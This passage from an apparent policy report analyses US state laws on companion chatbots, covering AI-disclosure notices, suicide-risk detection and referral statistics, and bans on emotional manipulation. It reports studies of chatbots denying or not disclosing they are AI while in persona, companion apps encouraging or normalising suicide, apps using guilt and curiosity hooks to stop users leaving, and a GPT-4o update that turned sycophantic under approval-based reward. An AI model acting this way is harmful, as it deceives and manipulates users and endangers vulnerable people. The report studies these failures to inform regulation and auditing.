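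The lapse of California's rules may have little practical effect, because New York's three-hour rule stays in force and Washington's and Oregon's rules begin the same day. An operator with one national app can leave its reminders running, and would save almost nothing by switching them off for Californians unless the reminders reduce use. If operators do switch them off in January, that will be weak evidence that the reminders reduce use.

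From July, Adam's Law requires a notice "reinforced periodically during extended interactions". A fixed three-hour interval would make little sense because the law limits sessions to one hour by default. But "periodically" doesn't give rivals a common interval to adopt. One operator might choose 15 minutes and another 55, and both could defend the choice.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum suggests in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) that some operators may show Washington's hourly notices to all users, because they would otherwise have to work out who is a minor and run two notice schedules. That would make Washington's interval a national standard without any other state adopting it. An hourly interval would fit California badly, however, because the notice would reach a child just as the default session ended.

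### When a pause ends an interaction

Suppose a New Yorker chats for 2 hours and 50 minutes, takes a 15-minute break, and then chats for another 2 hours and 50 minutes. If the interaction continued through the break, a second notice is due at about the time the user returns. If the break ended the interaction, the user may see only one notice in almost six hours, because the opening notice need not appear twice in a day. Gluck found the same uncertainty in SB 243, which does not define a "continuing" interaction or set how long a pause must last to restart the countdown to the next notice.

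Washington has no once-a-day exception, so the same user should see a second notice on either reading. An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, separately required a notice whenever the user began a new session, but the final law does not. An operator could argue from this deletion that a new session is not a new interaction, but then the old interaction has presumably continued and its time still counts toward the three-hour notice.

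The wording for minors is even less precise. Washington's hourly notice applies during "continuous" interaction, whereas its rule for all users uses "continued", so on a strict reading any real pause might restart the hour. Oregon's law requires a reminder every three hours "of interaction", which could mean cumulative time or three hours at a stretch. If the time is cumulative, a 15-year-old who chats for 45 minutes a night would get a reminder every fourth night; otherwise, that teenager would never get one.

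### Whether notices change what users do

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the state's disclaimer rule, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that even people who know they are talking to AI begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

Some users interrupted by a reminder that they are talking to a machine may already know this and feel attached to it anyway. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an edited post by a user of the companion app Replika. The user began by acknowledging that the companion was a program, then wrote "My AI was real to me" and worried about what would become of it if the conversations stopped. The paper uses the post as an illustration, and it proposes causes of harm for others to test without measuring any. One post also proves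 little about users in general.

Experiments have found large effects from disclosure where people did not already know they were talking to a machine. A 2019 study in *Marketing Science* by Xueming Luo and colleagues covered more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by about 80 per cent, and customers became curt and rated the caller as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Those customers learned from the notice that the caller was a chatbot, whereas someone opening a companion app for the hundredth time already knows that.

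Labels also affect how comforting people find a reply. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues gave people AI-written replies labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. These exchanges are closer to companionship than a sales call is, but labeling a reply as human or AI differs from reminding someone who chose to talk to an AI that it is a machine.

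For break reminders, the nearest large test I would trust comes from gambling.

In 2015 Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared 1.6 million online slot-machine sessions in which a message appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. A plain message led 0.67 per cent of the players who saw it to stop. Adding advice and a comparison with other players roughly doubled this to 1.39 per cent, but nearly everyone still kept playing. Gambling differs from talking to a companion chatbot, but players who reach 1,000 games resemble the heavy users a three-hour reminder is meant to reach.

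None of these experiments followed people through months of conversation with a companion that periodically tells them it is a machine, so they do not show how much the required reminders reduce attachment or time spent with the companion.

### Whether reminders can hurt

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that mandatory reminders could backfire. Many users already know that the chatbot is not human, and some confide in it for that reason. Reminding an isolated person that their only source of support is not human may make them feel more alone. Because the reminders run on a timer, one could also arrive while a user is describing their despair.

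This risk is plausible, but the evidence for it is about as thin as the evidence that reminders help. Flexible timing could partly address it. Adam's Law would let an operator delay a notice for a few minutes during a crisis, while a fixed three-hour maximum only lets the operator show it early. Presentation may matter too, since a banner from the app is probably less jarring than a beloved character suddenly saying it is a machine.

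Another reply is that honesty matters even if it doesn't reduce screen time. Knox and colleagues count deception among the basic harms a companion chatbot can do, alongside lower well-being and lost autonomy. That supports giving a truthful answer to anyone who asks and a clear notice at the start. It gives much less support to repeating the notice every hour to an adult who has never doubted that the chatbot is a machine.

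### What disclosure does for competitors

A required notice coordinates competing companies only to the extent that it affects users' behavior. If users ignore the notice, *g*, the extra profit from breaking a rule in the earlier inequality, is close to zero, and even a small expected penalty secures compliance. But each company could then have posted the notice alone without losing users, so the law has solved no coordination problem. If notices drove users away, as they did Luo's customers, *g* would be large, no company would want to go first, and a common rule would be valuable.

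Notices might still help companies trust each other a little. Any company can open a competitor's app on 1 January and see whether the notice is there, which is an easy check on whether the competitor takes the statute seriously. But the notice is only weak evidence about conduct that is more profitable and harder to see.

The rule against claiming to be human probably matters more, because a character that insists it is real may retain some users better than one that admits it is a machine. Washington's law also treats any violation as an "unfair method of competition" under the state's consumer protection act. That act lets anyone injured in their business or property sue, so a rival might conceivably sue, though it would have to prove that it lost customers because of the violation.

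### Testing the duties from outside

An auditor can check most of this with a black-box test, which uses only the product's inputs and outputs. For Washington, the auditor opens one account as an adult and one as a 15-year-old, sends a bland message every two minutes, and records the screen. After 3 hours and 10 minutes, the adult account should have shown at least two notices, one at the start and one by the third hour, and the minor's account at least four. By repeating the test with pauses of 5, 30 and 120 minutes, the auditor can learn how the operator interprets "continuous", though not whether that interpretation is lawful.

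The auditor next asks the chatbot whether it is human. The wording should vary, since a filter may catch the obvious question but miss a misspelt or indirect one. The R-U-A-Robot dataset (Gros et al., 2021) contains more than 2,500 ways of asking. The auditor asks a sample of them early in a conversation and again after a hundred messages, then sorts the answers by whether the chatbot admits to being a machine, evades the question or denies it.

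Chatbots are most likely to fail the test when they are playing a persona. In 2025 Alex Diep gave sixteen open-weight models professional roles and, over 19,200 trials, asked about the source of their expertise. At the first question, models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AI 30.8 per cent of the time, and models playing a neurosurgeon 3.5 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 2.8 to 73.6 per cent. In a further experiment, explicit permission to disclose raised the rate from 23.7 to 65.8 per cent, so an operator may be able to fix much of the problem with a line of instructions. However, these models failed to volunteer that they were AI rather than denying it when asked directly, and newer models may behave differently.

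If a chatbot never claims to be human in 300 independent trials, an auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of false claims under those conditions is below 1 per cent. But if an app's users ask whether they are talking to a machine a million times a year, a rate just under 1 per cent would still mean nearly 10,000 false answers.

Washington's enacted law requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, so one false answer does not by itself establish a violation. An earlier draft required operators to prevent such claims outright, and a single recording might have been enough to prove a violation. Under the enacted law, a recording is only evidence of how good the measures were. This protects a careful operator from liability for a rare slip, but it leaves rivals unsure what failure rate the state will tolerate.

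Fiction makes it harder to decide when a chatbot should say it is a machine. A user may write a character who is a human nurse, ask her in the story whether she is real, and want her to say yes. Washington's law has no exception for user-requested role-play. An operator could have the chatbot stay in character until the user seems to be asking in earnest, but an auditor working from a script never asks in earnest, and the chatbot has to guess the intent behind identical words.

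## Detecting and responding to suicide risk

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a companion chatbot that she no longer wants to be alive. Under the crisis protocols that all twelve states require, the operator's software must recognise the message as a sign of risk and refer her to a crisis service. The operator must also keep the chatbot from encouraging suicide. Some states require the operator to do more if she keeps talking about suicide or seems to be in immediate danger.

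### Detection and referral

California and Oregon both call for "evidence-based methods", but for different tasks. Oregon requires operators to use them to detect suicidal messages. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) calls for them in its section on annual reports, for "measuring suicidal ideation". Neither law names a method or sets a minimum accuracy. Clinicians have tested questionnaires such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, but these usually rely on set questions, while an operator's software has to interpret whatever a user writes.

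The Washington State Legislature requires only "reasonable methods", though these must also cover eating disorders. Article 47, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), also requires "reasonable efforts". Gluck thinks Washington's wording may allow more variation between operators. A court deciding what is reasonable would probably look at what competitors do. One company's better detector could therefore raise the standard for everyone, but a crude keyword filter could look acceptable if the whole industry used one. Under an "evidence-based" standard, an operator should at least be able to produce research showing that its method works.

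Washington requires reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it, while Oregon's protocol only has to prevent encouragement. A chatbot that neutrally explained a method might therefore put its operator in breach of Washington's rule but not Oregon's.

| Law | Detection standard | Required response | Published count of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | "Reasonable efforts" | Referral to a crisis service | None |
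| California, SB 243 | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation | Referral; protocol to prevent suicide content | Yearly, through the Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Oregon | "Evidence-based methods" | Link to the 988 crisis line, or a youth line for under-25s; further intervention if the user continues | Yearly, on the operator's website |
| Washington | "Reasonable methods" | Referral; measures against content that encourages or describes self-harm | On the operator's website and in its app |
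| California, Adam's Law (children only) | None stated | Referral; parental notice or direct helpline access if there is a "credible and imminent threat" | None |

### Why most alerts are false alarms

People rarely express suicidal intent to a chatbot, so even a good detector's alerts are mostly false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

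At that share, 1,500 of 1,000,000 users would be at risk. For illustration, we assume that the detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of the people at risk, and a specificity of 99 per cent, meaning that it correctly does not flag 99 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
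| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, or about 12 per cent, are correct. The detector misclassifies only a small share of people, but people who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a low error rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

OpenAI's 0.15 per cent only approximates the share of users at risk. Some suicidal people never mention it to a chatbot, and some people who do mention suicide are writing fiction. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's own detection methods, and the company warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. An operator that counted the alerts in the table would conclude that 1.1 per cent of its users were at risk, more than seven times the true share. Companion apps may attract more people in distress. If 1.5 per cent of their users were at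 risk, about 58 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

An operator can reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold, but will miss more people at risk. With a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent, nearly half the alerts would be correct, but the detector would miss 600 people instead of 150. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases.

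The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what follows an alert. An unnecessary hotline number irritates a user for a moment, but an unnecessary message to a parent could do a teenager far more harm. It makes sense to refer users to a hotline on weak evidence of risk and to require stronger evidence before doing anything else.

### When the danger grows

Adam's Law sets a higher threshold of this kind. According to the text in GovBuddy, an operator that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a parent, give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988 or a similar helpline, or both. Notifying a parent is an option if the child's account is linked to the parent's and the notice would not put the child at risk of serious harm. Operators must warn children with linked accounts in advance that a parent could be notified,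 and must tell the child if they notify one.

The statute does not define "credible" or "imminent". A teenager with a detailed plan for next month might be in credible danger but not imminent danger. The duty also begins only once the operator "determines" that the threat exists, so a company whose software never identifies one does not have to escalate. A court might still find that such a company lacked an adequate protocol.

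If an operator notified parents after every alert in the base-rate example, 88 per cent of the notices would be mistaken. If it added a second check that confirmed 80 per cent of the true alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, it would send 1,080 correct notices and about 500 mistaken ones, so 68 per cent would be correct. However, the two checks together would miss 420 of the 1,500 people at risk.

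Operators have several reasons to choose the helpline instead. They avoid sending mistaken notices and don't have to judge whether a child's home is safe. An operator that notifies a parent must also preserve conversations indicating self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years, and those conversations could become evidence in a lawsuit. On a plain reading, offering the helpline does not trigger that duty, which otherwise applies only if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot.

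The choice also lets operators compete on whether they notify parents. A teenager who wants to hide a crisis from her parents may prefer an app that never notifies them. Requiring both responses would remove that advantage, but some teenagers might then leave their accounts unlinked or stop confiding in any app.

Oregon's escalation rule also covers adults. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the chatbot must intervene further, in a way the operator has developed using "clinical best practices and expertise". Gluck notes that the law doesn't define "additional intervention", so operators can't tell whether more supportive conversation is enough or they need to involve a human.

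Recognising that a crisis is growing often requires memory. A chatbot may need to know what a user wrote yesterday to tell whether "I'm doing it tonight" refers to suicide or homework. OpenAI has developed safety summaries that carry this kind of context within and across conversations. New York's October law may prevent operators from doing the same for minors. Its twelve-hour limit on using personal details covers mental-health information and also rules out anything from an earlier session, with no exception for safety. Adam's Law also turns off memory by default, but it exempts information needed to keep a child safe. A New York operator could argue that Article 47's duty to detect suicide risk justifies using the older messages, though a cautious lawyer might advise against relying on that argument.

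### How chatbots perform in tests

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of companion apps with general assistants. The researchers, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, created six simulated users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. They tested each user at two stages, ideation (suicidal thoughts without a specific plan) and planning (which involved a method, means or timing). A language model played each user in ten 20-turn conversations per stage with each of eight chatbot configurations, for a total of 960 conversations. Another model, GPT-5.4, then labelled nine kinds of harmful and seven kinds of protective behaviour.

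| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The gap was wider in conversations about suicide planning than in those about ideation. From ideation to planning, GPT-5.5's average number of harmful behaviours per conversation fell from 3.0 to 1.3, while Replika's rose from 6.0 to 18.0 and Character.AI's "Best Friend" rose from 10.6 to 21.2. For Grok, the share of conversations with at least five instances rose from 65 to 100 per cent. In 170 of the 240 planning conversations with companion apps, the chatbot glorified or normalised suicide, moved the user closer to acting, or supplied harmful methods. These counts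 suggest that the apps became considerably more dangerous as the crisis grew, although Liao and colleagues describe harm from companion apps as "crisis-agnostic".

The Character.AI characters also became worse at judging the danger. Their responses fully matched its seriousness in about 62 to 88 per cent of ideation conversations but only 17 to 28 per cent of planning conversations. An operator that relied on a similar model to decide when a threat was credible and imminent could miss the cases in which Adam's Law requires escalation.

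However, chatbots that recognised the risk did not always respond safely. Grok recognised it in 85 per cent of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them. The companion apps often listened without judgement at the ideation stage, but their referral coverage was only 5.4 per cent, compared with 82.9 per cent for the general assistants.

That low figure does not prove that the apps broke the law. The tests took place between May and July 2026, when New York and California already required referrals, but the simulated users were Singaporean. An operator could have obeyed both states' laws without showing referrals to users elsewhere.

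The scores also depend on a single AI judge. Six experts reviewed the behaviour definitions, but the paper reports no human check of the judge's labels on the conversations. The researchers add that the judge may have reacted more strongly to explicit talk of planning. It is also an OpenAI model, so it could favour GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model and one of the best performers. Bias seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 10 to 92.5 per cent, but it could easily change the order of two models with similar scores.

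Leading general models appear to be improving. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported on more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Leading models explicitly encouraged suicide far less often than earlier versions had. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent. A reply might urge the user to seek support and also supply the note, and an auditor who checked only for a hotline number would pass it.

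Chatbot safeguards are known to be less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in these conversations, and that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated the severity of what users wrote. By October 2025, the company reported over 95 per cent reliability on a new set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. This was its own test, and even specialists find a good response hard to define. Clinicians rating its models' replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

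Twenty turns is also very short compared with months of companionship. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), simulated users got to know Replika before raising dangerous subjects. Across 1,674 exchanges, 15.2 per cent of Replika's replies were harmful. The rate was highest, at 62.5 per cent, when simulated users with eating disorders talked about compensating for food they had eaten. This finding supports Washington's decision to include eating disorders in its protocol.

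In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead studied about 47,000 turns of conversation with real people. In one part of the study, 110 participants talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. Over that time, the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions, and it more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere when their distress was internal rather than caused by outside events. A one-afternoon scripted audit would miss this drift. The decline in questions is the firmer result, because the model that labelled the turns found only about a third of those that human annotators counted as pushback, boundary-setting or referral.

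### Why operators may stop at a referral

An operator acting alone might worry about interrupting people with hotline numbers. In the base-rate example, about 1 per cent of users would see a number they didn't need, and some might feel watched and try a rival app. If every app has to show hotline numbers, users can't avoid these interruptions by switching.

That worry may never have mattered much to the largest developers. The general assistants usually gave referrals in Liao's tests in Singapore, where no American state law applied. Two months before Article 47 took effect, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described OpenAI's work on making emergency services easier to reach. A common minimum could change more among companion apps, which seldom gave referrals in the same tests.

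Detecting suicide risk well also creates a legal risk for the company. If an operator's software flags a boy as suicidal and the chatbot continues a romantic story, his parents can use the logs as strong evidence of negligence. A company with a poor detector has fewer such logs. The laws partly counter this by requiring detection, but each operator still chooses its own threshold for flagging a user.

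The law firm Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* suggests that companies confirm who would be liable for detection failures and review their insurance. Wrongful-death cases are probably a larger risk than Oregon's fixed damages, and Oregon's law does not shield operators from them. If all 150 people missed in the example were Oregonians, and each won the $1,000 minimum for a single violation, the operator would owe $150,000. A wrongful-death case could cost much more.

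Giving a user only a crisis line number takes little effort, and the operator can easily prove it with a screenshot. Asking what has happened, whether the user has a plan and who could come over takes longer and gives the chatbot more chances to say something harmful. A cautious operator may therefore have the chatbot show the number and change the subject, even though the user may not be willing to call. GPT-4.1's shift from questions to referrals resembles this pattern, but Chu and colleagues did not test whether fear of liability caused it.

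Sustained support is better than a bare referral only when the chatbot is good at providing it. Some products would be better if they said less. Liao's results give little reason to prolong a conversation between a suicidal teenager and an app that becomes more harmful once she describes a plan.

The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* proposes a narrow affirmative defence, a legal argument that would protect operators with certain safeguards, including a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. This would make detection less risky for companies, but it could also give them more reason to do nothing beyond the referral. A legislature could avoid that by limiting the defence to operators that also follow up with users and look for cases their software misses.

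### What outsiders can test

A researcher with a test account can send messages ranging from vague hopelessness to an explicit suicide plan and record whether a referral appears. The same black-box test can show whether Oregon's required link works, how the chatbot responds if the user persists, and whether it gives harmful advice alongside the hotline number. If a parent account is linked, the researcher can also check whether a notice arrives. But a missing notice would not establish a violation of Adam's Law, because the operator may have chosen the helpline instead.

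Such a test cannot measure how many real users at risk the detector misses. That requires logs, and even with logs the missed cases are hard to find. In the base-rate example, 150 of the 988,665 unflagged users are at risk, or about one in 6,600. A reviewer who read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would probably find no one at risk.

### Why referral counts cannot rank operators

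California, Oregon and Washington require operators to disclose how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that New York's Article 47 has no reporting requirement. California's first reports, due from July 2027, should cover 2026. Oregon's reports are due by 31 December each year, so data for 2027, the first full year in which it requires referrals, may not appear until the end of 2028.

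Consider three operators, each with 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at risk. Each sends one referral to every user its detector flags.

| Operator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Referrals reported | People at risk missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | 11,335 | 150 |
| B | 90% | 99.9% | 2,349 | 150 |
| C | 60% | 99% | 10,885 | 600 |

B has the best detector and reports by far the fewest referrals. C misses four times as many people as A but reports only 4 per cent fewer referrals. B would rank last if readers took a high count as a sign of diligence, and A would rank last if they took it as a sign of a dangerous product.

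Real operators will also differ in size, and dividing the referral count by the number of users would correct for that. It would not fix the ranking here, since all three operators have the same number of users. The useful denominator is the number of users who expressed suicidal thoughts, which an operator can estimate only by checking conversations its detector did not flag. A single user may also receive several referrals, so the count may exceed the number of people referred.

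SB 243 makes the problem harder to correct because the annual report "shall include only" the referral count and descriptions of the operator's protocols. A company that wanted to give its number of users would have to publish it elsewhere. An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. The draft also required regular third-party audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The detection count would have had much the same flaw as the referral count, but regulators could have learned something about a chatbot's conduct from how often it raised suicide.

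In *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*, the crisis-line nonprofit Lines for Life expects referral data sent to the state's health authority to help measure the law's impact. An earlier version from the Oregon Legislative Assembly required reports to that authority, but the final law only requires operators to post them on a public website. The posted referral count will not show how many people then contacted a crisis line, or whether it helped them.

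Liao's comparison avoids the denominator problem because every chatbot was tested with the same number of simulated users at risk. States could require operators to publish their results on a common test like this alongside their referral counts. States would need to keep changing the test conversations, or operators could train their chatbots to pass without making them better at helping real users.

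## Limits on emotional manipulation and engagement design

A companion app can display every required notice and refer every suicidal user to a hotline, yet still make a teenager feel guilty about logging off. Washington, Oregon, California and New York have passed rules against this kind of conduct towards minors. Washington's law uses the term "manipulative engagement technique" for chatbot conduct that exploits emotion to prolong use, such as expressing hurt when a user says goodbye.

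These duties affect an operator's income more directly than disclosure or crisis duties do. A notice costs almost nothing, and crisis referrals concern a small share of users. Attachment, flattery, memory and long sessions affect nearly every user, and they are much of what a companion app sells. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that New York's 2025 law used unsolicited questions about a user's feelings to help define an AI companion, and that its 2026 law bans the same questions for minors (reported in Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). If only one operator gave up such features, its rivals would have the better product.

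### Statements, settings and purposes

The provisions fall into three types. Output rules ban particular statements, regardless of the reason for them. Settings rules specify product features, such as session length. Purpose rules ban conduct because of its aim, such as praise "designed to" prolong use. The legislatures did not use these categories, and a few provisions fit two of them.

| Law | Output rules | Settings rules | Purpose rules |
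|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Simulated distress or guilt when a minor wants to leave; mimicking romance; urging secrecy from parents; purchases framed as necessary to the relationship | None | Excessive praise designed to build attachment or prolong use; outputs designed to promote isolation; statements designed to discourage breaks |
| Oregon | Simulated distress or abandonment when a minor wants to leave; simulated emotional dependence; simulated romantic interest | None | Variable rewards or affirmations used to reinforce behaviour or maximise engagement |
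| Adam's Law | Romantic interest; disproportionate flattery; discouraging breaks; encouraging reliance for emotional support; claims of a special understanding of the child | Default limits on time, memory and notifications | None in its list of banned outputs |
| New York, S9051-B | Flattery; emotional appeals; personal opinions; implied personal relationships; unprompted questions about feelings | No use of personal details from an earlier session or more than twelve hours old | Optimising engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails |

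Three of the eight techniques Washington lists depend on what a statement was designed to do, as the wording in Gluck's comparison shows. California's Adam's Law addresses the same conduct by banning praise that is "disproportionate to the context", which a reader can judge from the conversation without knowing why the chatbot produced the praise.

The laws also differ in how much failure they allow. Washington, Oregon and California require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent the banned outputs. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) instead prohibits design features that produce such outputs "at any point" in an interaction. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether a single unexpected reply could make an operator liable. An operator could argue that such a reply is not a design feature, but no court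 has ruled on this.

New York's flattery rule also became broader as the bill moved through the legislature. In the New York State Senate's first draft, a chatbot broke the rule only if it put flattery over the user's safety. Legislators removed that condition and also dropped the draft's ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me". Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no mention of flattery, personal opinions or engagement optimisation in the governor's press release, so a company that read only the release would have missed the broader rule. Bot Mutiny also found a news report that gave the start date as 1 June 2027, but the bill text gives 1 January.

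### The default limits in Adam's Law

The default settings in Adam's Law limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day, block push notifications, and turn off persistent memory, which lets a chatbot use earlier conversations in later ones. A parent can change these defaults only through a linked account, so all four remain in place for a child whose parents never open one.

The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They may continue an old conversation, as long as the operator does not use stored conversations to build a lasting profile of them. The text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, also appears to let operators with effective controls switch memory on by default for this age group. Such controls include ones that stop the chatbot from returning to topics the operator considers risky for children.

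The one-hour session limit may do little more than interrupt a child's use. The law sets no minimum gap between sessions, so a child could apparently close the app, reopen it and begin the second hour. The daily limit is firmer because it covers all the companion chatbots one operator controls, which prevents an operator from offering two hours in each of five apps.

A teenager who reaches a two-hour daily limit on one app can still spend two hours on a rival's. Suppose 1,000 teenagers each spend four hours a day with operator A, another 1,000 spend four hours with operator B, and all of them move any time they lose to the other app. If the limit covers both operators, each still gets 4,000 hours a day, and the teenagers' screen time doesn't change. If it covers only A, A's total falls to 2,000 hours and B's rises to 6,000. Teenagers attached to one character would probably not move all their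 lost hours, so a common limit would reduce total use, and each operator would bear part of the loss.

### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps from the Google Play Store. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

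| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4 per cent covers the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the figure to 31 per cent. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming that the chatbot would suffer, pressing the user to answer a question, and describing a physical attempt to stop the user.

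These were short conversations with a simulated user, and the apps may have changed since 2025. But the short length makes the result more striking in one respect, because the chatbots were already pleading with the user after only four messages.

The researchers then tested how the tactics affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages copied from the app audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

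| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleading and neediness | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

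All five manipulative replies kept people longer, and enjoyment did not explain why. The hint worked by making people curious, while the more forceful replies provoked anger, which led people to write back but not to stay longer. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, in which about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed a little longer out of politeness.

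A third experiment, with 1,160 adults, compared the hint after 5 minutes of conversation with the hint after 15. It worked equally well at both times, so the effect does not seem to need a long relationship. The state rules protect minors, but every participant was an adult, so it is unknown whether the effect is stronger or weaker in teenagers.

### What the tactics are worth to a company

Manipulative goodbyes lengthen conversations modestly. De Freitas and colleagues also found farewells in 11.5 per cent of real conversations on Flourish and 23.2 per cent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The hint added about 82 seconds per goodbye. Averaged over all conversations, that is 9 to 19 seconds each, or roughly 1 to 2 per cent of a 15-minute chat. In the payoff model, a developer that exploited users while its rival held back earned 30 per cent more. The extra minutes from goodbyes alone would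 not produce a gain of that size.

Two things could make manipulative replies to a goodbye worth more to developers. Farewells appeared in more than half of the most engaged conversations, so the tactic reaches heavy users most often. The experiments also measured only the minutes after one goodbye, but most of the revenue may depend on whether the user returns the next day and renews a subscription.

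The last column of the table matters more for coordination. Pleading kept people 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell but raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70. If people act on such intentions, a company that removed the pleading would gain users, even without a law that made its rivals go first. Hinting at something more to say had the largest effect on time and messages, and the study found no increase in users' wish to leave, complain about the app or hold the company legally responsible. A common minimum would do the most good for this tactic, because a company that gives it up alone loses attention to rivals and apparently gets nothing back.

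Yet the laws' clearest rules cover conduct that users already dislike, and their least clear rules cover the use of curiosity to keep someone from leaving. Washington and Oregon ban simulated distress, loneliness and abandonment when a user says goodbye, but "before you go, I want to say one more thing" contains none of these. A prosecutor in Washington could argue that the statement was designed to discourage breaks, but would have to prove it. Under Adam's Law, the same words might count as discouraging a child from taking a break, with no need to prove intent. New York's ban on emotional appeals would fit poorly, since curiosity is not usually considered an emotion in this sense.

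The apps' behaviour suggests that nobody had tuned it very carefully for profit. Hints that something was still to come held attention best but made up only about 16 per cent of the manipulative replies. A company that had tested its farewells systematically would presumably have used such hints more. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from deliberate instructions, optimisation or side effects of training.

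### How user approval can reward flattery

Developers commonly refine a language model by rewarding replies that people prefer. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found, in a set of human preference data, that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched their own views. A model trained on such preferences can learn sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale after it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and endorsing reckless decisions, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traced the problem to several changes that had each looked helpful, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that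 the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update. A company that followed only its approval ratings would have had no reason to withdraw it.

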